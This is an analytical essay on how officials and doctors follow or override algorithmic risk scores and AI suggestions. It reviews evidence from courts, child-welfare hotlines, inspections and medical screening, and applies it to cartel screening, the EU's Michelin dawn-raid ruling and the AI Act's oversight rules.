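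Many American courts give judges a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence before trial. Reformers expected these scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. According to the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, the scores had no effect or a much smaller one than expected, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed them.

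The pattern of overrides could also be unfair. In Kentucky, the gap in detention between Black and white defendants widened after the state introduced scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges generally overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In this case, their discretion made the outcome depend on the judge and the defendant's race rather than correcting the tool's errors.

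Court data from Maryland resemble those from Allegheny because some of Maryland's sentencing recommendations contained human errors. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. Randomised evidence on judges is thinner. Grimon and Mills point out that a 2023 evaluation covered only one judge, who may not be typical.

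Hotline staff mainly corrected scores that were too low, where following the score might have left a child in danger, while the Maryland judges mainly corrected recommendations that were too harsh. This may be because officials check most carefully for the mistake they would most regret. For a cartel reviewer, that mistake is probably a needless investigation, which her superiors will notice more easily than a missed cartel. If so, she will look harder for reasons to drop a flag than for cartels the screen has missed. She might do the opposite if the authority's leaders publicly count new cases.

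### Advice that fits what officials already believe

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Public-administration researchers tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to judge a teacher and received a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

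In the first experiment, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert, and the later experiments confirmed this. The researchers describe this result as a lack of evidence for automation bias, but the test is narrow because it only compares the two sources of advice. People may give too much weight to both, and the comparison would then show no difference. A reviewer who accepts a flag as readily as a colleague's tip may still be checking too little.

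The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Alternatively, officials may differ from the ordinary citizens who took part in the first two experiments.

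A score can also counter a stereotype. In the Colorado trial, staff without the tool investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even when the underlying risk was similar. With the tool, they investigated fewer of the Black children who had low scores, and harm did not clearly increase. This result is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

Cartel reviewers mostly judge firms, but they also have beliefs about which industries collude. A reviewer might immediately accept a flag on road builders but look for innocent explanations for a flag on software suppliers. This is partly reasonable, since base rates of collusion differ between industries. It becomes a bias if the difference in treatment is larger than the difference in base rates, or if an industry's reputation comes mainly from where authorities have looked in the past.

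Police officers show a similar tendency. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found, as its full title states, that street-level bureaucrats trust AI recommendations "if they confirm their professional judgment". This protects against some of the software's mistakes but wastes much of what the software can contribute. Suppose that staff would already have suspected 50 of the 170 rigged tenders that the screen flagged. If they pursue only the flags that match their suspicions, they will appear to use the screen with healthy scepticism, but it will not help them find the other 120.

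### What Dutch benefits staff knew about a flag

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that human review can achieve very little if reviewers do not know why the software flagged a case. The tax authority used a model to score benefit applications for the risk of errors and fraud, and foreign nationality could raise the score. Staff manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no explanation of the scores.

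A reviewer in this position could check a family's paperwork, but could not see that nationality had contributed to the suspicion, and so could not object to it. She also could not tell whether a missing document had caused the flag or was just something she had found because she was looking. Many files contain small faults, and a reviewer who assumes there is a good reason for a high score may take the first fault she finds as that reason.

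The scandal had other causes, including rules that made parents repay large sums over minor errors, so it does not measure how biased the reviewers were. Staff in the Allegheny case also had no explanation of the score, but they still corrected many errors because they could compare it with a call they had just taken and with the family's records. A score without reasons is therefore most dangerous when the reviewer has nothing else to compare it with.

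### Why some officials override well and others badly

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where there is already a true answer that someone could in principle discover. They have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting tasks, such as predicting who will miss a court date. Cartel review is diagnostic, since the firms either have or haven't colluded, so by this reasoning staff would defer too much to the flags. But tax audits are also diagnostic, and inspectors in Senegal, if anything, used the risk score too little. Some practical features of the work seem to explain more than the type of task does.

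| Study | What officials knew besides the score | Who did the work on an accepted case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachas and colleagues | Experience with local firms | The inspectors themselves | They skipped many of the score's cases, and their own uncovered more evasion |
| Glaeser and colleagues | General beliefs about restaurants | The inspectors themselves | They skipped many of the algorithms' picks, which had more violations |
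| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the family's records | Another social worker | They followed the score partly and corrected many that were too low |
| Grimon and Mills | The allegation and recent changes in the family | A separate investigator | They used the score without following it, and injuries fell |

Officials who had to do the follow-up work themselves skipped the software's cases, while those who could pass the work on came closer to using the score as its designers intended. There are too few studies to establish a cause, but workload is a plausible one, because an inspector with a full schedule must give up one of her own cases for each one she accepts from the software. At a competition authority, a data unit loses little by forwarding too many flags, while the investigators who receive them have a strong incentive to drop them. The data unit could therefore defer too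 much to the software and the investigators too little.

Whether overrides improved decisions seems to have depended on what the officials knew. The hotline staff and the Colorado teams had fresh information about the particular family that was not in the model's data. The restaurant inspectors relied on general beliefs about old businesses and seafood, which predicted violations less well than the city's own records did. By this reasoning, a cartel reviewer should override a flag confidently if she knows that two of the bidders shared a quarry that year, but should be more hesitant if her only reason is that engineering firms are usually honest.

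Overriding a score well may also depend on skills that become rarer as staff use the software. The Allegheny staff had learned to judge reports without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would notice its errors as often. Competition authorities have staff who learned to investigate cartels from complaints and leniency applications. Because leniency applications are falling, new staff may learn to recognise cartels mainly from flags and so have less experience of their own to check a score against.

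## Evidence from medicine and how far it applies to cartel cases

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one of the few studies to measure whether people lose a skill once software takes over part of it. The Polish study covered 19 experienced endoscopists whose centres introduced AI to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of cases during the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients might explain some of the drop.

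Medicine offers better measurements than public administration because doctors often learn the correct answer. A biopsy, a careful cell count or a cancer that appears a year later can show whether the doctor or the software was right.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

An early measurement comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had made the system up. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

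| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

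These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. Nobody rated the mammograms without help, so the two effects can't be separated. For example, if the inexperienced group would have scored 60% alone, correct suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The fake system was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

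A smaller study of brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 cases with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, the study is too small to rule out a modest effect on very experienced readers.

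Reviewers can also make omission errors, in which they miss something because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not apply to ordinary screening.

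Experience seems to protect doctors from wrong advice better than it protected the German judges from anchoring. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Knowledge of AI may protect doctors less than experience does. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, but those who received some wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who did not. Because all 44 were trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

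### Pathologists who abandoned a correct answer

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI system instead of a fake one. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the same images and the AI's estimates on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

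The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of the 560. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6 to 11%.

Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Software can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while moving some of them to the wrong side of a threshold. A cartel reviewer's probability estimates could likewise improve even as she opens some investigations that she would correctly have declined without the software.

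The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave in when the advice was wrong. If the AI contradicted a correct expert in 120 assessments, for example, the experts would have given in about a third of the time. A cartel reviewer who could correctly clear all 1,470 wrong flags in the earlier example on her own, but gave in to a third of them, would wrongly accept 490. That is 30% of all flags, compared with 7% of the experts' assessments, because more of the advice she receives is wrong.

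Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist might estimate 24% one week and 27% a fortnight later, crossing the threshold through ordinary inconsistency. The study had no second round without AI to measure how often this happens.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that treats the final estimate as a weighted combination of two numbers:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × expert's earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

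In this model, which also includes a constant and an adjustment for each expert, the AI's figure had almost as much influence as the expert's own. That may be reasonable, because someone combining two independent and equally accurate estimates should weight them about equally. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the expert's had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts seem to have recognised much of the bad advice but not ignored it completely.

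These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. An expert's second estimate and the AI's figure both track the true percentage, so they would be correlated even if the expert had not seen the AI's figure. The missing control round would have helped here too.

Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of correct judgements that experts abandoned was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. In those cases, however, their final answers were further from the truth under the countdown, an average of 27.8 points away instead of 19.4. This difference is fragile because each condition had only 19 such cases. Pathologists and cartel reviewers also usually face the pressure of a long queue rather than a countdown.

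The sample and setting also limit the results. The researchers recruited the 28 participants through a professional network, and 15 of them had more than 15 years of experience. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, so a less experienced group might have relied on it more. The participants also worked online without the patients' clinical details, and may have taken less care than they would at work.

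### A trial in which AI improved screening

The strongest evidence for AI comes from a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

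The AI advised radiologists and also determined how many of them read each examination. It scored each examination from 1 to 10, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that those scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. This cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising a screening programme, and it cannot show how much the AI influenced any one radiologist.

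Software can bias some judgements and still improve results overall, because it changes many judgements at once. Suppose there are 100 cancers, with invented numbers close to the trial's, and the AI marks 85 of them and misses 15. A radiologist working alone would find 65 of those 85 and 9 of the other 15, or 74 in total. With the AI, she finds 77 of the 85 but only 4 of the 15, because she looks less carefully where there is no mark. Her total rises to 81 because twelve more women have their cancers found with the help of the marks, although five others are worse off because of her omission errors.

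Whether the AI helps depends on what share of the cancers it marks. Compared with working without AI, the radiologist in this example is 14 percentage points more likely to detect a cancer the AI marks and 33 points less likely to detect one it doesn't. If these effects stayed the same and the AI marked fewer than about 70% of the cancers, the radiologist would detect more cancers without it.

Staff who rely on a cartel screen would miss few cartels they would otherwise have found, because without the screen the authority would examine hardly any of the 10,000 tenders in the earlier example. Radiologists, by contrast, read every mammogram even without software. The risk is greater for cases that reach the authority another way, such as the municipal buyer's complaint, which a reviewer closed because the screen had found nothing.

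Hospitals can also use AI without showing radiologists its opinion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than conventional reading by two people.

### When people with AI beat either one alone

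The Swedish radiologists improved with AI, but people who receive good advice do not always use it well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.23 standard deviations).

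Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

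Newer experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The researchers also excluded simple predictive models, so the results apply more to tools that summarise a case file than to current cartel screens.

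Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reviewed 52 studies and found that AI helped clinicians, but that the two together rarely performed as well as they could have. Doctors can also give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they discounted it.

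As long as a person has to make the decision, it matters more to an authority whether officials with AI do better than officials alone than whether they do better than AI alone. The comparison with AI alone can still help the authority divide the work. Software is probably better than people at picking suspicious tenders out of 10,000, and a person with access to invoices and emails is probably better at judging one of them. If so, Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that letting staff adjust the screen's ranking by instinct would do harm, while giving them the flag as one piece of evidence in a full review would help. Nobody has measured how reviewers and screens perform separately on the same cartel cases.

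People and AI models also work better together when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI models did best because their errors partly cancelled out. This is another reason for a cartel reviewer to look at evidence beyond the bids.

### How cartel review differs

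The sizes of these effects depend on conditions that differ from those at a competition authority. The likely directions of these differences, given in the last column of the table, are all inferences.

| Feature | Medical and official tasks | Cartel review | Likely effect on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | About 0.8% in Swedish breast screening, but much higher in many experiments | Unknown, and probably low outside targeted markets | Lowers acceptance of wrong flags, raises neglect of correct ones |
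| Feedback | Within about two years for most scans, and on the first visit for many inspectors | Often years for a pursued flag, and seldom any for a dropped one | Raises both |
| Time per case | Seconds or minutes for an image or a hotline report, weeks for a full tax audit | Hours or days at the desk, then possibly years | Lowers automation bias, raises confirmation bias |
| Certainty about the truth | Often high after a biopsy or an inspection | Often low without a confession or documents | Raises both automation and confirmation bias |
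| Incentives | Doctors answer for missed cancers as well as needless tests | Needless investigations are easier to see than missed cartels | Lowers acceptance of wrong flags, raises neglect of correct ones |
| Later checks | Further tests, and another screening round | Several for a pursued flag, few for a dropped one | May raise careless acceptance, and leaves neglect uncorrected |

The base rate matters because reviewers learn on the job how much to trust a tool. Most suggestions in the mammography experiment were right, so radiologists had a reason to trust them, whereas most flags from a broad cartel screen are wrong. Staff who screen only suspicious markets would be closer to the radiologists' position.

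Poor feedback is probably the most important difference. Restaurant inspectors see the kitchen the same day, and tax inspectors usually learn how much a firm evaded. In Brazil, four years passed between the first analysis of the bids and the search warrants. Even in hospitals, staff can fail to notice a bad tool if they see its results one at a time. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, close to the 10% in the cartel example, and it missed two thirds of cases. Poor feedback may also explain some of the disappointing experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had neglected conditions that help people learn.

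Extra time should help a cartel reviewer if she uses it to find new evidence. German screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, and cannot investigate each woman's history. A cartel reviewer can spend a day finding out whether two bidders share a supplier. But a long investigation also gives her more time to become attached to a theory than a radiologist has when she moves to the next image after a minute.

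A wrong flag is harder to refute when the truth is uncertain. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when doctors can easily check its advice, as when it marks a spot on a scan. It may help less when checking the advice takes the same reasoning as solving the case. In one trial, 50 physicians working on written cases scored 76% with GPT-4, an older language model, and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A flag for shared file metadata is like the marked spot because staff can easily check it. A high score based on the spread of bids is more like a diagnosis from a colleague who isn't available to explain it.

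Vaguer tasks may not always produce more bias. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the correct diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the software was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong. That gap is smaller than in the mammography experiment, even though autism is harder to diagnose than a mammogram is to categorize. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why.

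Doctors have more balanced incentives than cartel reviewers. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable both for following wrong advice and for ignoring correct advice. A cartel reviewer who drops a correct flag faces little comparable risk.

Later checks reduce the harm from a wrong flag more reliably than they reduce the bias. In an interim analysis of the Swedish trial, about 2.2% of women in the AI group were recalled for further tests, which showed before any treatment began that more than 70% of them did not have cancer. Cartel reviewers who count on a later check may take less care, and a flag they dismiss may never be checked again. A missed cancer may be found later through symptoms or another mammogram, but an undetected cartel can go on submitting bids that look much like the ones the reviewer has already dismissed.

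## What the law asks of the human review

A company can ask a court to examine how competition officials got from a flag to a raid, though officials have no equivalent of the biopsy that can show doctors whether they were right to trust the software. Michelin, the French tyre maker, asked for such a review after the European Commission searched its offices in early 2024. The Commission had picked out the tyre industry by running software over public statements, and its staff had then read the statements themselves. On 9 July 2025 the General Court, which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions, upheld most of the order for the raid and annulled the rest.

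### From word pairs to a raid

Nobody had complained about the tyre makers, but the Commission was monitoring earnings calls, in which a listed company's managers present its results and answer financial analysts' questions. Competitors can listen too, so a manager who tells analysts that prices must rise may be talking to them. Duso, Harrington and colleagues (2025) explain in *Public Communication and Collusion* that such statements can replace a secret agreement or support one. Cases that depend mainly on public statements are rare. In one Dutch case, three mobile operators were accused of using the trade press and conferences to signal higher rates. The case ended when they promised not to announce future prices or terms in ways that would leave consumers worse off.

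Duso and colleagues built a screen for such signals using about 367,000 transcripts of calls by some 15,000 companies between 2004 and 2022. They compiled a dictionary of words and word pairs from earlier research, antitrust guidelines and expert advice. One indicator measures how much a company talks about strategy, and another how much it talks about competitors, competition or the industry. Companies often discuss strategy but mention competition less. The full measure also includes what a company's rivals say, since a signal achieves little if nobody responds.

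Geza Sapi, one of the four co-authors, is a senior economist in the Commission's cartel directorate and has worked on the tyre case. An early version of the analysis informed the Commission before it decided on the raids. The published method is therefore a good guide to the Commission's approach, but not an outsider's assessment of how well it worked.

The Commission's search used nearly 100 word pairs about strategic decisions, such as "price discipline", and more than 400 about how competitors were behaving or would behave, such as "industry following". According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*, around half of the several hundred thousand calls contained none of these pairs. The main tyre makers' calls contained so many that they ranked among the top five or ten in the whole dataset, the law firm Goodwin (2025) reports.

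If half of the calls contained no listed pair, the other half, well over 100,000, contained at least one. The presence of a pair therefore meant very little, and the flag depended on how often the pairs occurred. But some industry will top any such ranking, even if nobody is colluding. Tyre makers could also rank high for an innocent reason. Rubber and oil prices change a lot, so analysts may ask tyre makers more often than other companies whether they will raise their own prices.

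Commission staff then read the tyre makers' calls, including some the screen had not flagged, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. They found remarks about how competitors should set prices, leading or following on price, and how rivals might react to a price change. Some of the phrases the Commission cited are suggestive, such as "we want to send a signal". Others, such as "we are able to", could occur in almost any call, so the staff's suspicion must have depended heavily on context.

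According to Cartel Damage Claims' *Fear of talking?* (2025), the Commission also noticed that tyre makers tended to talk about price increases when their costs were rising and to discourage price cuts when their costs were falling. Firms that aren't colluding also raise prices when costs rise, so the talk of increases proves little. The remarks against price cuts are better evidence of collusion, because competition normally pushes firms to pass on lower costs, but a manager might make them just to reassure investors about profits.

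The Commission ordered the inspection on 10 January 2024. Between January and March, its officials searched Michelin's offices, questioned several people and copied data from laptops and phones, according to a summary of the case by the Court of Justice of the European Union. They inspected other tyre makers too. Duso and colleagues call this the first investigation the Commission launched solely because of its screening of public data.

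### What the General Court decided

Michelin argued that the Commission had not given adequate reasons for the raid. It also argued that the raid was arbitrary and disproportionate, and so violated the company's right to the privacy of its premises.

The Commission can order such an inspection without a warrant from a judge. But it must already have sufficiently serious indications of an infringement, and a court can check afterwards whether it did. Duso and colleagues note that the US Department of Justice needs a search warrant, for which it must show "probable cause", and that this may be a higher standard than the Commission's.

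Michelin argued that the Commission had chosen the tyre industry arbitrarily, because nothing showed that suspicious word pairs were less concentrated in other industries. The judges disagreed. According to Ashurst's *General Court*, they found the counting method sensible and pointed out that Commission staff had also examined the content and context of the statements. The human review therefore helped the Commission in court. Duso and colleagues summarise the ruling as finding that the Commission's screening method justified the inspections. This is right only if "screening" includes the staff's reading of the statements, because the judges did not have to decide whether the word counts alone would have been enough.

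Michelin also offered innocent explanations for the suspicious statements. It said that its managers had made all of them in reply to analysts' questions, and that a listed company must keep investors informed. The judges held that the Commission's interpretation only had to be plausible, and that other explanations become relevant later, if the Commission decides to penalise the companies. They did not find Michelin's explanations false. Even if such remarks were normal in the industry, the Commission was entitled to check its suspicion.

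This standard is lenient, but a strict one might be unworkable. To rule out innocent explanations, the Commission might need the internal emails and drafts it hopes to find in the raid. If it asked for them by letter, a guilty company might destroy them. The judges accepted that this risk existed even though the statements were public.

Michelin won on one point. The Commission's order covered a main period and an earlier one. The Commission had analysed calls from both periods in the same way but had found no suspicious statements from the earlier one, and it could not explain why. It relied instead on later calls in which managers referred to past increases in raw material costs. ECIJA's *EU General Court partially annuls European Commission raids on Michelin* (2025) reports that the judges read the earliest of these remarks as only a reminder that such increases were nothing new and that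 the manufacturer had passed them on to customers before. The remark did not reveal any plan for future prices, so the judges did not accept it as a sign of coordination.

The Court annulled the order for the earlier period, and the Commission cannot use evidence it seized from that time. European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) gives the cut-off as 16 January 2019, whereas Goodwin treats the dates as undisclosed. According to the Court's summary, the judges considered the stated reasons adequate and annulled part of the order because the Commission lacked evidence for that part. This contradicts Goodwin, who writes that the Commission's reasoning lacked clarity.

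*Michelin declines further EU court fight over tire-cartel raids* (Crofts, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Michelin had chosen not to appeal. The Commission was still investigating the tyre makers in October 2025, and it has no legal deadline for finishing. The ruling on the raid does not settle whether the companies broke the law.

### What the judges did not test

The Commission's treatment of the earlier period looks like confirmation bias. Its staff had formed a theory about the main period, and they took ambiguous recollections as support for extending it, although their own search had found nothing from the earlier years. But an order that covers more years lets officials copy more documents, so the Commission may have included the earlier period as a precaution, without strongly believing that the firms had colluded then. Automation bias is less likely, because officials who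 deferred to the software would have dropped a period in which it had found nothing useful.

For the main period, the judges asked whether the staff's interpretation of the calls was plausible. To detect the flag's influence, one would also need to know whether staff would have found the same sentences suspicious if the screen had flagged a different industry, and the judges did not ask this.

Suppose, for example, that firms are colluding in two of the ten top-ranked industries. Careful readers find suspicious statements in both of those industries and in two of the other eight, so firms are colluding in half of the industries they report. Readers who expect to find signals report the same two industries and six of the others, so firms are colluding in only a quarter of the industries they report. In either case, the authority can show a court real quotations and a plausible interpretation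 of them, so a court that sees the file on only one industry cannot tell which kind of reader produced it.

Some of the Commission's steps may have reduced the problem. Staff read calls that the screen had not flagged, so they could see how the tyre makers normally talked, though they still knew the industry was under suspicion. According to Goodwin, the Commission also said that comparable reviews of other sectors had shown such statements were not standard behaviour. This is the right kind of comparison because it helps show how often honest firms make the same remarks. It is most convincing if the readers did not know which industries the screen had picked out, and much less so if they expected to find nothing in the other industries' calls.

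Judges also assess all the indications together and accept that they can reinforce one another. But if the screen flagged a call for the words "price discipline", an official who quotes those words does not reinforce the flag. She adds information by reading the context or noticing what the screen did not count, such as whether managers argued against price cuts just as costs were falling.

An interpretation can be plausible but unlikely. In the earlier example, a raid was worthwhile only if the probability of collusion was above 50%. An official who put it at 20% might still meet the legal test, because the test does not require her to estimate a probability. The judges leave innocent explanations until after the raid, so only someone inside the authority can consider them beforehand.

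Court review also depends on who sues. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court restricts scope of dawn raids* reports the Commission's observation that its inspections at other premises were neither challenged nor annulled. If its orders against the other tyre makers covered the same earlier period, they probably had the same weakness, but no court examined them. Goodwin notes that companies that challenge the Commission's investigative measures usually lose, which also makes suing unattractive.

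### The duty to give reasons

EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions, so that the people affected can defend themselves and courts can review the decisions. De Cooman argues that this duty would prevent an authority from justifying an investigative step merely by pointing out that an AI system had recommended it. He relies on *HeidelbergCement*, a March 2016 judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice.

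In that case, the Commission suspected several cement makers of a cartel and ordered HeidelbergCement, a German producer, to answer a very long list of questions. By then, more than two years had passed since its first inspections and it had already opened formal proceedings, yet it described the suspected infringement too briefly and vaguely for the company to judge whether the Commission needed the information. The Court of Justice therefore annulled the order.

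De Cooman's conclusion follows readily from this case. If a vague description by officials was inadequate, a bare number would be too, because a company cannot tell from a score of 0.9 what agreement it is supposed to have made, with whom, or for which products.

*Michelin* supports this conclusion only in part, because the Commission did not have to mention the screen in its order. It had to state as precisely as possible what it suspected and what it was looking for, but not the evidence behind the suspicion. It could also use open-ended terms such as "including" and "at least". Michelin first learned of some facts and evidence against it from the Commission's defence in court.

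An official who accepts a flag without thinking could therefore still satisfy the duty to give reasons if she describes the suspected cartel clearly. The company's main protection is the separate requirement of serious indications. De Cooman is probably right that a score alone would not meet this requirement, given how much weight the judges put on the manual reading. The judges did not have to decide this in *Michelin*, because the Commission had more than a score.

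The two cases also concern different stages of an investigation. In *HeidelbergCement*, the Commission had been investigating for years and could easily have given fuller reasons. A raid usually comes near the start, when an authority knows least, so the courts expect less detail. A flag has the most influence at this early stage, when the duty to give reasons is weakest.

An older judgment, given by the Court of Justice in 1991, is more relevant to deference. It concerned an electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich had imported from Japan. The Commission had followed the advice of a group of experts and refused to exempt the microscope from customs duty. It always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information, but the experts lacked the technical knowledge that the case required. The Court held that the Commission must examine all the relevant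 aspects of a case carefully and impartially, and that it had failed to do so.

The same reasoning could apply to a cartel screen. An official who follows every flag because she has no other information is not examining the case carefully, even if her written reasons are good. But the microscope case concerned a final decision on customs duty, and a court might demand less of a preliminary decision to investigate. A company would also find it hard to prove that officials always followed the screen, because the company would normally see only its own case.

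None of these duties helps when a reviewer wrongly drops a flag. The Commission must give reasons when it rejects a formal complaint, but a flag has no complainant to receive them. An authority that worries about lawsuits will therefore keep careful records of the flags it pursues, but has little legal reason to record why it dropped the others.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers cartel screens

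Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

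The experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed suggest that making people aware of a bias does little to reduce it. Article 14 does not specifically require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs, and it does not mention anchoring or confirmation bias. An authority might formally comply by providing a clear manual and a day of training, even if its reviewers still forwarded almost every flag.

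It is also doubtful whether Article 14 applies to cartel screens at all. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The models that Huber and Imhof trained probably qualify, because they learned from past tenders how to weigh the statistics. A program that counts word pairs from a list people drew up probably does not. The dictionary method that Duso and colleagues describe may well fall outside the definition, even though Noerr's *AI-assisted analysis of companies’ public communications triggers EU Commission’s antitrust Dawn Raids* (2025) refers to "(AI-)screening tools" in the tyre case.

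An AI system is high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers uses in education, employment, migration and law enforcement, but not competition enforcement. The closest category is law enforcement, which in the Act means work on criminal offences, and the Commission's cartel fines are not criminal under EU law. Most of the listed law-enforcement uses also concern individuals, for example assessing the risk that a person will commit an offence or profiling people during a criminal investigation. Software that scores tenders or companies does not assess or profile individuals.

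The Act's treatment of tax and customs authorities supports this reading. Under its preamble, systems these authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The preamble does not extend this to competition authorities, but much of their work is administrative in the same sense.

The answer might be different where cartels are a crime, as rigging bids for public contracts is in Germany. The uses listed in Annex III include evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation, whether or not the evidence is about individuals. A prosecutor who used software to judge whether a witness's account of a cartel was reliable could come under the Act. So could an authority with criminal powers that used a map of links between firms and individuals, like the one in BRAVA, to profile particular managers. Ordinary screening would be harder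 to fit into the list, because a flag only suggests where to look for evidence.

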